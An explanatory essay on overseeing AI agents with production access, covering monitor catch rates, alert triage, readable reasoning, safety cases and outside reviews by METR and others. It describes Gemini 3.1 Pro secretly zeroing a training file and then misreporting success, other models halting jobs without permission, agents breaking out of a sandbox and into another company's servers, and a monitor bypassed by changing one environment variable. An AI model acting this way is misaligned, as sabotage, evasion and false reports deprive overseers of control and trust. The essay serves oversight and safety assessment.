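Monitors do better when they can read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that access to reasoning raised average catch rates from 52% to 80%, which cut missed cases by more than half. Charnock and colleagues don't report the test conditions or the number of false alarms, so a company can't assume it would see the same gain. But an improvement is plausible, because deleting a file may look like ordinary tidying unless the monitor can also read that the agent wants to remove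 evidence.

Anthropic still had a reason to hide the agent's reasoning from the auto mode classifier. When it tried including the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the classifier did worse at recognising actions that went beyond the user's request. Companies can use one check that ignores reasoning, to stop harmful actions whatever the agent wrote about them, and another that reads it, to detect bad intentions behind actions that look harmless.

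An outside reviewer from METR tested Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks in spring 2026 and found several weaknesses that the developers had missed. Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

### How one real alarm gets lost

In this illustrative example, a company's agents take a million actions a day, one of which is seriously harmful. The company's monitor catches 80% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Even this low false-alarm rate produces 1,000 false alarms a day, so when the monitor does catch the harmful action, that alarm is one of 1,001.

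If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes about 83 hours a day, which is more than ten people's full working days. If the company has only two reviewers, they can check fewer than 200 a day. Unless the real alarm is near the top of the list, they will probably not reach it that day.

A second filter can reduce the work. If it removes 95% of the false alarms, 50 remain, which one person can check in about four hours. But if the filter also discards one real alarm in five, as Anthropic's did in its small test, the chance that the harmful action reaches a reviewer falls from 80% to 64%.

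| Arrangement | False alarms per day | Time to check them | Chance that the harmful action reaches a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone, with enough reviewers | 1,000 | 83 hours | 80% |
| Monitor and second filter | 50 | About 4 hours | 64% |

Even after filtering, reviewers would see about 80 false alarms for each real one. They could easily start dismissing alarms out of habit, as people do with approval requests. The company could test for this by occasionally adding a known harmful case and counting how often reviewers recognise it.

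The company could also rank alarms by the damage the agent could do. An alarm about an agent that can delete training jobs should come before one about an agent that can only edit a draft. The company could group alarms from the same session so that a reviewer assesses them together instead of one at a time.

Repeated harm is easier to detect. If an agent does the same harmful thing three times and the monitor has an independent 80% chance of catching each one, the monitor has about a 99% chance of catching at least one. In practice the chances are rarely independent, because a monitor that misses an action once is likely to miss it again. And if the first action is irreversible, catching the third doesn't undo the damage.

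A false alarm creates much less work when it triggers an automatic block than when it goes to a human reviewer. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, auto mode would wrongly block 4,000 of a million harmless actions, but in most cases the agent would try another way. It is therefore practical to block doubtful actions automatically and send people only the cases that need investigation.

### Whether reasoning will stay readable

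Monitors that read a model's reasoning depend on the model writing down what it is thinking. In pre-deployment tests, the UK AI Security Institute found that newer models are harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that some properties that monitors rely on are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

One reason is that models can do more reasoning without writing it down. The institute estimated the difficulty of mathematics problems by how long a strong student would take to solve them. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems of about six minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that could plan a harmful action without writing it down would leave less for a monitor to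 read.

Training can also make written reasoning less reliable. If a developer rewards a model for its written reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, even if it doesn't reflect what leads to its actions. Developers try to avoid this, but Charnock and colleagues report that, because of a technical error at Anthropic, rewards in 8% of training episodes depended partly on the model's reasoning. Anthropic has since added technical measures to make such errors less likely.

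A catch rate measured with one model may therefore overstate the rate for the next. A company that gives an agent access partly because it can read the agent's reasoning should measure the catch rate again, with and without the reasoning, when it changes the model. If the two rates are now similar, reading the reasoning no longer adds much protection, and the company has to rely more on blocking dangerous actions and limiting what the agent can reach.

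## Arguing that the access is safe

A safety case is an explanation of how the limits, checks and backups together keep the risk acceptable for one agent on one system, set out so that other people can check it and argue with it. A manager needs this explanation to decide whether to grant access, because a tested backup or a monitor with a good catch rate isn't enough by itself to justify the decision.

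### The parts of a safety case

Suppose the online shop wants its agent to fill the two new name columns unsupervised. The safety case starts with a top claim, the statement the shop wants to establish. This could be the claim that no customer's correct name will be permanently lost. "The agent is safe" would be too vague to test.

The safety case then describes the system and its setting: the model, its tools, its login, the table it changes and the location of the backups. An omission here can undermine the rest of the argument. In its follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar asked which internal systems a compromised model could reach, a question it said the company had not fully answered. Without that answer, nobody outside the company could complete this description for Anthropic's agents.

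Sub-claims divide the top claim into statements that people can check separately. The shop's sub-claims might be that the agent's login can't delete the old name column, and that an engineer will compare the old and new names before deleting that column. Each sub-claim needs evidence. For the first, an engineer could use the agent's login to try to delete the column on a copy of the database with the same permissions, and record that the database refused.

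Assumptions are conditions the shop relies on without testing, such as nobody changing the table's permissions during the job. Writing them down makes it easier to notice when one stops being true.

The case should also include the strongest counterargument, which here is that an engineer who compares only a sample of names could miss a rare error and then delete the only correct copy. The shop could respond by keeping the old column for longer. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers' reports present the best arguments against their own conclusions, and note that engineers in the nuclear and aviation industries commonly do this to find gaps in their evidence.

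Safety cases come from industries such as offshore oil and gas. British regulators began to require them for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Each operator had to show how it controlled the hazards of its own platform, instead of only following a general list of rules.

AI developers cannot currently meet the standard of proof that some industries expect. An engineer can calculate the load at which a steel beam will fail, but nobody has a comparable theory of when a language model will misbehave. A safety case for an agent therefore has to rely on organised judgement about incomplete evidence.

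### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues suggest three grounds for arguing that a model won't cause serious harm. The model may not be skilled enough to do the damage and evade oversight, it may not be inclined to cause harm, or permissions and monitoring may be enough to stop it.

An argument that a model lacks the means to cause harm is the most likely to fail as models improve. For example, in February 2026, one of the four main claims in Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 was that the model had limited ability to reason without writing its thoughts down and limited ability to act as an agent, including on long software tasks. By August, the corresponding claim was only that models were unlikely to be good at hiding what they did. Even while such an argument holds, a developer has to consider that a model might deliberately underperform on tests of its abilities, or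 gain new abilities when given better tools.

Evidence about motive includes tests that give a model a chance to misbehave when it seems to be unwatched, studies of its internal activity, and records of bad behaviour in real use. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about motive to eventually become the most important, because very capable models in wide use may have both the means and the opportunity to do harm. But a model can behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, and more capable models may be better at recognising this.

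Misbehaviour by another company's model is also evidence about the motives of a developer's own models, because the suspected causes of misalignment, such as rewards that favour the wrong behaviour, aren't specific to one company's training methods. Delaney and colleagues therefore want each developer to explain why it doesn't expect similar behaviour from its own models. Since July, that explanation has had to cover what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

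The argument from opportunity is strongest when people regularly attack the safeguards to test them. It becomes much harder to defend once models are better than people at software engineering and security, because the models may find flaws that the designers missed. A breach should reduce confidence in safeguards that look adequate on paper.

This scheme covers deliberate harm, so it needs adjusting for ordinary mistakes. An agent can delete the wrong table without any motive to do harm, and a more skilled agent should be less likely to do so. Of the three grounds, only limited opportunity protects against both mistakes and misalignment. An online shop should therefore base its case mainly on limits on what the agent can reach. A frontier developer whose agents write training code can't remove the opportunity without giving up most of the work, so it also needs good evidence about motive.

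### Added risk and total risk

Delaney and colleagues propose that internal use should not carry meaningfully more risk than publicly available AI systems and other tools already do. A developer would not have to show that it carries no risk.

Comparing an internal model's risk with the risk already posed by public models works well for some kinds of misuse. If a dishonest employee could get the same help with a cyberattack from a public model, blocking the internal one would prevent little harm. The comparison is less useful for production access. No public model can edit a developer's graders or delete its training jobs, so nearly all the risk comes from granting the access.

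The proposal counts wider access as a source of added risk, so if applied carefully, it is almost as strict for production systems as a limit on total risk. But a developer might compare only the models' abilities. It could say that its internal model is just slightly more capable than its public one, and ignore that the internal model has an administrator's login.

Comparing each new model with public models can also let risk build up over time. Suppose a developer treats a 10% increase in risk as too small to matter, and each new model adds 10% and then becomes the public baseline for the next. After ten models, the risk is about 2.6 times the original, although every model passed.

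An absolute standard avoids this by setting a maximum chance of a particular harm over a given period. A company can apply such a standard to the loss of a database, but would struggle to apply it to a global catastrophe, because nobody can measure the chance of one well enough to compare it with the limit.

In its February report, Anthropic assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. It also assessed absolute risk, meaning the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. Assessing absolute risk is useful because a developer can't then excuse its own practices on the grounds that its competitors are just as careless. But Anthropic expressed the results in words such as "very low", and set no numerical threshold at which it would have to stop. It also weighed the risks against the benefits of its work,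 and concluded that its development and deployment passed a "societal cost-benefit test".

An absolute limit is the better standard for access to production systems wherever a company can estimate the harm. The company chose to give the agent that access, so it should be able to justify all the resulting risk.

### How Anthropic divides the risk

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains the fullest public argument of this kind. Its chapter on misalignment covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat stronger model the company uses only internally.

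Six of the eight pathways to harm involve Anthropic's own work, including sabotaged safety research and a model copying itself to outside systems. The other two are undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions in major governments.

Anthropic is concerned here with very large harms. Its April assessment of Mythos Preview gives the example of actions that raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. An agent that deleted a thousand training jobs would fall far short of that, so a "low" rating in this chapter doesn't mean that such accidents are rare.

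Anthropic defines risk as the total catastrophic harm it expects from misalignment after its safeguards have done their work. It divides this into three parts:

Total risk = harm through the eight pathways + harm through other pathways + harm from deliberately engineered misalignment

Engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or an AI model creates on purpose, for example by planting bad training data. The first two parts cover unintended misalignment.

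Anthropic then divides the harm through the eight pathways according to the kind of misalignment. "Known" misalignment is the kind that the company has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is either "pervasive", affecting a model's behaviour across a broad range of inputs, or "context-dependent", appearing in so few situations that tests could plausibly miss it. Anthropic breaks each of the three into the same factors:

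Risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Most of its eight claims give a rating to one or more of these factors.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm if it exists | Share that safeguards fail to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low (claim 2) | Low (claim 5) |
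| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (claim 3) | No separate rating | Somewhat low (claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low, including the chance that it exists (claim 4) | Low (claim 5) |

Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, supports many of the others. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways represent the dangers well enough, and claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low.

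Zvi points out that the formulas are true by definition and doubts that anyone could measure the quantities in them. The formulas are still useful for showing what an argument depends on. For example, Anthropic accepts that known misalignment exists, so this part of its case depends entirely on the harm being small and the safeguards working.

For claim 2, Anthropic relies partly on evidence that when its models misbehaved, they did so to complete their tasks and showed no sign of pursuing a wider goal. Zvi thinks Anthropic may be putting too much weight on this. The attack on Hugging Face supports his concern, since OpenAI's agents appear to have been trying to do well on a test when they broke into another company's servers.

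Claim 4 is weaker than claim 3, as Anthropic acknowledges, because rare misbehaviour is harder to find. Zvi calls the evidence for it little more than Anthropic's past experience. He also warns that the model might misbehave specifically when it is confident that it isn't being tested, or when it has a chance to gain a lot. In that case, misbehaviour that was rare overall would be concentrated in the most dangerous situations.

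Zvi rejects claim 6, that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. If a model were misaligned in most of what it did and nobody had noticed, the safeguards would already have failed in an important way.

Claim 7 has a similar weakness. A developer that lists eight dangers and prepares for each has learned little about how it would cope with a ninth. The list has also narrowed, since Anthropic's threat model included innocent mistakes in high-stakes settings in February but excluded "honest mistakes" by April. Zvi argues that most of the damage at OpenAI, including damage to its training pipeline, was incidental to what the agents were trying to do.

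### What depends on claim 1

Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight the company relies on. Models did badly on its tests of reasoning without writing their thoughts down, keeping secrets out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only at well-chosen moments.

Much of Anthropic's other evidence is that it looked for problems and didn't find them. This evidence is reassuring only if the searches would have exposed a misaligned model.

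Anthropic supports Claim 3 with experience of earlier models, experiments in which models were deliberately trained to be misaligned, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It judges that each line of evidence alone makes pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that all four together make it "very unlikely". That inference is valid if the lines of evidence are reasonably independent.

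Suppose a developer initially puts the chance of pervasive misalignment at 10%, then runs three checks that would each miss it 20% of the time. None finds anything. If the checks fail independently, all three would miss a misaligned model only 0.8% of the time, and the remaining chance of misalignment is about 0.09%. But if a misaligned model that passes one check always passes the others, all three would miss it 20% of the time, and the remaining chance is about 2.2%, nearly 25 times as high.

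Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if claim 1 were false, and lists as a limitation of its case that the model may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. Zvi thinks claim 1 is probably true for now, but objects that the evidence comes from tests, and a model that was good at hiding its abilities might recognise a test and hide them there too.

Claim 1 depends on models lacking the means to deceive, and Delaney and colleagues expect this kind of argument to weaken first. The UK AI Security Institute's finding that newer models can solve harder problems without written reasoning suggests that this is already happening. When the claim fails, it will also weaken Anthropic's evidence about motive and its confidence in monitoring, which might otherwise have compensated.

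### From repeated attempts to mitigation

Claim 5 is the part of Anthropic's case most closely tied to production access. For reversible harm from internal use, apart from deliberately poor work across safety research, the argument has four steps:

1. A model that was inclined to cause this harm would probably try many times.
2. Many of those attempts would happen where monitors are watching.
3. The monitors would probably detect at least one.
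4. Once staff knew about it, they would probably prevent the catastrophe.

An agent trying to poison training data might have to add many bad examples over several weeks, because a few might have little effect on the next model. If a monitor flagged one batch, staff could search for the rest and remove them before training.

The second step depends heavily on where the agent works. In August, Anthropic's more thorough monitor still sampled the company's common coding harnesses far more heavily than other internal tool-using traffic, of which it read 0.2%. If an agent made ten attempts in the common harnesses, the monitor would very probably read at least one. In the other traffic, the chance would be about 2%, and the agent would have to make about 1,500 attempts for that chance to reach 95%. These figures assume that the monitor recognised every attempt it read.

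According to rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents behind the higher risk rating all happened in the traffic that the monitor sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic also disclosed that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring, but left the details out of the public version. It has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents, which strengthens this step.

Zvi objects to the third step because developers already tolerate some misbehaviour. If dangerous misalignment looks like the corner-cutting that staff see every week, a monitor can flag it without anyone realising that it matters. The fourth step can also fail, as it did when OpenAI received an alert on 27 June and traced it to the right test, but let the test continue.

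The unmonitored agent that deleted other jobs on Anthropic's cluster didn't follow the chain at all. The accident was far too small to count as a catastrophe, but it shows that an agent can do damage on its first attempt, in a place without monitoring.

In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) had already concluded that its evidence was strongly reassuring about harm that would require a long, reliable and hidden effort, but less so about harm from "one-off actions", which would include deleting a database.

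The August report separately addresses irreversible harm from internal use, mainly the risk that a model copies itself to outside computers or runs a lasting unauthorised deployment. Anthropic argues that it would probably catch and contain either one. Zvi finds this unconvincing for a copied model, because it would be hard to contain once it was running on somebody else's computers. Controls that stop the weights from leaving therefore matter much more in that case than any later response.

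### Why the rating rose

Anthropic rated the risk this chapter covers "very low but not negligible" in February, and "very low, but higher than for previous models" in April. In August it raised the rating to "low".

Anthropic raised the rating mainly because of the UK AI Security Institute's test in late July, in which agents running Mythos 5 attacked real targets on the internet. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the report. As rud.is explains, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating as a precaution. It kept the new rating in its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, again citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures about cybersecurity tests.

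It makes sense to raise a risk rating without rejecting the argument behind it. Suppose an argument implies a risk of one in 10,000, but has a 5% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is one in 100. The overall risk is then about six in 10,000, and most of it comes from that 5% chance. Zvi agrees that the uncertainty justified "low". He also notes that claim 8 already rated the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", so the total could hardly have been lower.

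However, the higher rating doesn't show which claim became less certain, so it does little to help an engineer decide what an agent may do next week. If the incidents cast doubt on claim 2, Anthropic needs to learn more about how its models behave when a task is blocked. If they cast doubt on claim 5, it needs better monitoring.

The rating also didn't determine how much the company used its models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was not broadly slowing development. A safety case is more useful for controlling access if it states in advance which access the company will withdraw when support for a claim weakens.

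### A safety case for the database agent

A case for one agent on one database can be much more precise. The agent in the earlier cost example makes 400 changes a week to a live database, and one change in 10,000 destroys data. Suppose the company wants to let it work unsupervised for 13 weeks.

The top claim is that the agent's changes have less than a 1% chance of permanently destroying customer data during that time. The claim excludes entries less than an hour old because the company makes a backup every hour. It applies to one named model with a fixed set of tools and a login that works only on the live database, with backups kept in a separate account.

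| Sub-claim | Possible evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes at most 5,200 changes | A limit that the database enforces | Another agent using the same login |
| At most one change in 10,000 destroys data | Records of the same kind of work | A new model, or a planted instruction |
| Staff notice the loss while a good backup still exists | Daily checks for missing records, and backups that last 35 days | Damage that the checks don't recognise |
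| At least 99 restorations in 100 succeed | Repeated drills on full-sized copies | A change to the database software |
| The agent can't reach the backups | A failed attempt to reach them from the agent's machine | A key that somebody left in a file |

The agent makes 13 × 400 = 5,200 changes. The chance that none of them destroys data is 0.9999^5200, or about 59.5%, so there is about a 40% chance of at least one destructive error. The company therefore can't argue only that the agent will probably be harmless. To meet the 1% limit without backups, the agent would have to average no more than about one destructive error per 517,000 changes.

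The safety case therefore has to rest on recovery from backups. If one restoration in 100 fails, the chance of permanent loss over the 13 weeks is about 0.5%, which is within the limit. The risk stays within the limit even if the agent makes destructive errors almost twice as often as expected, up to about one in every 5,200 changes. With backups this reliable, the company can accept an agent that makes destructive errors about a hundred times as often as it could otherwise allow.

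The strongest counterargument is that the same event could destroy both the data and its backups. The 0.5% figure assumes that restoring from backup is no more likely to fail after an agent's error than at any other time. That assumption would have been false at PocketOS, where one request deleted both the data and its backups.

Suppose one credential reaches both the database and the backups. If every destructive error also deletes the backups, the chance of permanent loss rises from about 0.5% to about 40%. If one in ten does, the chance is about 5.5%, far above the limit. If one in 100 does, it is still slightly over 1%.

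The company could still make this mistake with a flawless record of restoration drills, because the drills show only that staff can restore a backup that exists. To support the last sub-claim, someone has to search the agent's machine for credentials, try each one on the backup account, and check who can change that account's permissions. This evidence also helps address misalignment and planted instructions, because a login without permission to delete the backups blocks the agent whatever its reason for trying.

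This safety case covers only permanent data loss. The company needs separate arguments about leaked data, outages and wrong values that nobody notices. An argument about leaks, for example, would depend on controlling outbound traffic rather than on backups.

A frontier developer could use the same method for an agent that restarts training jobs, because the developer can usually resume a job from a saved copy. The method works less well for an agent that edits graders, whose safety case would have to depend on finding a fault before training begins.

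### When a case lapses

A new model can invalidate the database agent's error rate as soon as the company installs it. A new tool or wider permissions can give the agent a route to the backups. An incident can show that a sub-claim was false from the start. The company should list these events in the safety case and name a person responsible for watching for each.

Delaney and colleagues propose that a developer reconsider its safety case whenever the means, motive or opportunity for harm has increased, or after a significant and unforeseen incident. If the change seriously undermines the case, the developer should send the regulator a comprehensive update within 14 days. If it affects only part of the argument, a targeted update by the same deadline is enough. The developer should also report every three months, because many small changes can together make a system much riskier.

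Their proposal wouldn't normally require a new report for one additional tool. This sensibly avoids constant reporting to a regulator, but it is too lenient for deciding what a particular agent may do. Giving the database agent a tool that manages backup storage would immediately invalidate its safety case, even though the model was the same.

Updating only the affected parts of a safety case saves work when a new model arrives. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 presents its alignment risk update as a set of changes from the earlier assessment, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). But a mistake in the original case can then carry over into every later version. In its August report, Anthropic warned that relevant abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow, so claim 1 needs a fresh look for each new model even if the safeguards haven't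 changed.

The fourteen-day deadline is for writing a report, and the agent may keep working until then. The database agent would make 800 changes in that time. If the company had just discovered that the agent's login could delete the backups, and every destructive error would do so, waiting two weeks would carry about an 8% chance of permanent loss. The company should withdraw the login at once and let the agent only propose changes until someone has repaired the safety case. For the case's normal expiry after 13 weeks, the company can set the agent's permission to expire on the same day, so that access stops unless someone renews the case.

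## Testing the evidence and bringing in outside reviewers

The safety case for the database agent depends on claims such as "at most one change in 10,000 destroys data" and "at least 99 restorations in 100 succeed". A company can gather evidence for such claims by testing the model's behaviour in invented situations, having somebody try to break the agent's limits, rehearsing recovery, and recording the agent's real work while gradually widening its access. The people who built the setup may overlook weaknesses in this evidence, so some developers now let outsiders examine it.

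### Behaviour tests

A behaviour test puts a model in an invented situation where it could do harm and records what it does. Testers can create an incentive to do harm that might arise only once a year in ordinary work, and nobody loses real data if the model acts on it.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on twelve models from six developers in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. Each model acted as a research agent at an AI company, with permission to edit code and run experiments. In the scenario, the agent's team planned to train a model in a way that would remove its internal representations of introspection. The agent had already objected twice, and the project lead had overruled it and restricted where it could post.

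In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the training job would alert the team, so it had to "intervene subtly". It found that the job would load a file from a cache without checking it, and put a file of zeros there. The job ran for three hours and finished normally but didn't make the planned change. Gemini reported success, and disclosed the swap only when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved file.

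Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each model and had another model classify the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the job in 19 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid interference in 200 runs, but all of them sometimes stopped or changed the job without permission and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of its 20 runs. Open interference is much easier to correct, but an engineer deciding whether an agent may control training jobs should still count it as a failure.

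In a test like this, bad results are stronger evidence than good ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered 11 times in 20 runs, which is reason enough not to let it edit training jobs unsupervised. A low rate may only mean that the scenario didn't suit the model, because Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and developed the scenario mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

Models may also recognise a test. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that the situation might be an evaluation. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show whether suspicion affected its behaviour. Other models may have suspected a test without writing it down.

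The same model can also behave differently from one run to the next. In a second scenario, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing a company. At the founder's request, it removed a $35,000 payment to him from a list of the company's assets. In a similar run, it recognised that the founder's figures would mislead investors and refused to send them.

METR put little weight on artificial demonstrations of misalignment when it assessed four developers in early 2026. It relied more on recorded incidents and on cases where models cheated on its own technical tasks, which did not include scenarios written to elicit misbehavior.

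### Trying to break the limits and rehearsing recovery

To test a sandbox, an engineer can put a harmless marker file outside it and ask a capable agent to retrieve the file. A person should supervise the test, which should run on machines that hold nothing valuable. The test agent also needs access to the same shared services as agents doing real work, since OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a shared package server.

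If the agent retrieves the file, the engineer has found a flaw to fix, but a failed attempt shows only that this agent found no way out in the time it had. OpenAI had also tested its sandbox before its agents escaped in July.

People can attack safeguards too. The METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026 tried to disable or fool the monitors. Charnock and colleagues describe one of the flaws this exposed. Changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read when they start) made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

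The researcher needed only modest effort to get past the monitors. But METR thinks the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, and it concluded that the models of the time would have found it very hard to get past the monitors. That conclusion depends on models having to plan in writing, which newer models need to do less.

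In a recovery drill, staff delete data from a full-sized copy of a system and restore it from a backup. The drill is most realistic if it starts without warning and uses only the people and logins available on an ordinary night. A single drill can reveal an expired password or a missing file, but one success doesn't show that 99 restorations in 100 would work.

### How much a clean record proves

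As the company gradually widens the agent's access, it builds up a record of real work, which avoids the artificial situations of a behaviour test. Destructive changes that a reviewer stops also count as failures in this record.

Suppose the agent destroys data in a fraction *p* of its changes, and each change is independent of the others. The chance that *n* changes are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After *n* clean changes, the company can set a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a clean record would be less than 5%.

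The table applies this rule to failure rates from the earlier examples, with the agent making 400 changes a week.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean changes needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 333, the break-even rate with separate backups | 1,000 | 2.5 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000, the rate in the safety case | 30,000 | 75 weeks |
| 1 in 33,000, the break-even rate without backups | 100,000 | 250 weeks |
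| 1 in 517,000, for a 1% risk of permanent loss over 13 weeks without backups | About 1.55 million | About 75 years |

Without backups, no realistic trial could support the 1% limit. Even one clean 13-week period supports only a rate of about one in 1,700, so the company can't use it to prove the rate in the safety case.

An agent also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. An agent that destroys data once in 10,000 changes on average has only a 5% chance of making 30,000 changes without doing so, while one that averages once in 100,000 has about a 74% chance. The trial can continue after a single failure, but the number of changes needed rises to about 47,000, which would take 119 weeks.

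The same rule applies to recovery drills. If 30 restorations all succeed, the true failure rate could still be about 10%. At that rate, the database agent would have about a 5% chance of permanently destroying data in 13 weeks, five times the limit in its safety case. It takes about 300 drills, all successful, to support a failure rate of 1%. Software could run one every night for ten months, but automated drills wouldn't test whether staff know what to do.

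In practice, even 30,000 clean changes may not support a claim that the agent fails at most once in 10,000 changes. Few companies will keep the same model for 75 weeks, and a new model may fail in new ways. When METR reviewed Claude Opus 4.6, it thought the differences from Opus 4.5 were plausibly large enough that the older model's good behaviour was not strong evidence that the newer one would behave well.

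The company could finish much sooner by testing the agent on a copy of the database, where 30,000 changes at one a second would take a little over eight hours. But the copy may lack the unusual names, half-finished repairs and planted instructions that cause trouble on the live database. If the model recognises the copy as a test, it may also behave better there than on the live database, however many changes the test includes.

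Failures can also happen together. If the agent writes one script each week and uses it for all 400 changes, a faulty script could make all of that week's changes fail. The company would then have 75 independent trials instead of 30,000, and the upper bound on its failure rate would be one bad week in 25.

A clean record is also weaker evidence when checks miss problems. If staff would notice only half of the destructive changes, the company needs 60,000 apparently clean changes to support the same rate. Anthropic's record of cybersecurity tests looked clean for months because nobody had noticed the break-ins.

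### METR's assessment of four developers

In its Frontier Risk Report, which covers February to March 2026, METR combined several kinds of evidence to assess whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning. It also shared details of how it used and monitored agents, along with non-public information about the models' abilities and the company's pace of progress. METR drew on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. It wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

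METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make it highly robust. The agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish, or appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

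METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents did much of what a rogue deployment would require, although OpenAI had started them itself.

METR acknowledged the limits of the exercise. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers wouldn't have known if one had joined and then left. Companies could redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

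METR needs good relationships with these companies to do its work, and it acknowledged that this had affected its decisions. However, the companies did not have the right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. METR's finding that small rogue deployments were plausible is more credible because it was unwelcome to the companies. The credibility of its finding that large rogue deployments were not plausible depends more on whether METR saw all the relevant evidence.

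### What METR disputed in Anthropic's reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own risk reports. It has agreed with several of the overall ratings while disputing the arguments behind them.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR objected that some misaligned reasoning might be simple enough for the model to do without writing it down, so Anthropic might be overconfident about both its monitors and the model's inclinations. METR also rejected the argument that a misaligned model would gain little by hiding its abilities, since such a model could wait for a better opportunity.

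METR's review improved Anthropic's report before publication. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three significant and nine minor, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of METR's objections.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6. One of its two main objections was that the model could probably recognise many of Anthropic's artificial tests, and Anthropic hadn't studied closely enough how this affected the model's behaviour. METR knew of misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and it had seen the model cheat in more than 10% of runs on one set of long software tasks. METR was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests.

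The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model couldn't do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had originally said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, and recommended tests that could rule out dangerous abilities more rigorously.

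METR still agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It said its confidence came partly from weeks of public use of Opus 4.6 without a major incident. A developer has no such record when it decides whether to use a new model internally.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Disagreements like this matter more for access than the overall risk rating does, because developers may tie extra safeguards to a threshold.

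### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

An outside team can also review a published safety case without the developer's help. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend). The reviewers work at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London.

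Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months. They first read the safety case separately so they wouldn't influence one another. They then checked its logic, listed ways the model could cause severe harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three arguments against DeepMind's conclusion. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter a developer's tendency to look for support for its own case.

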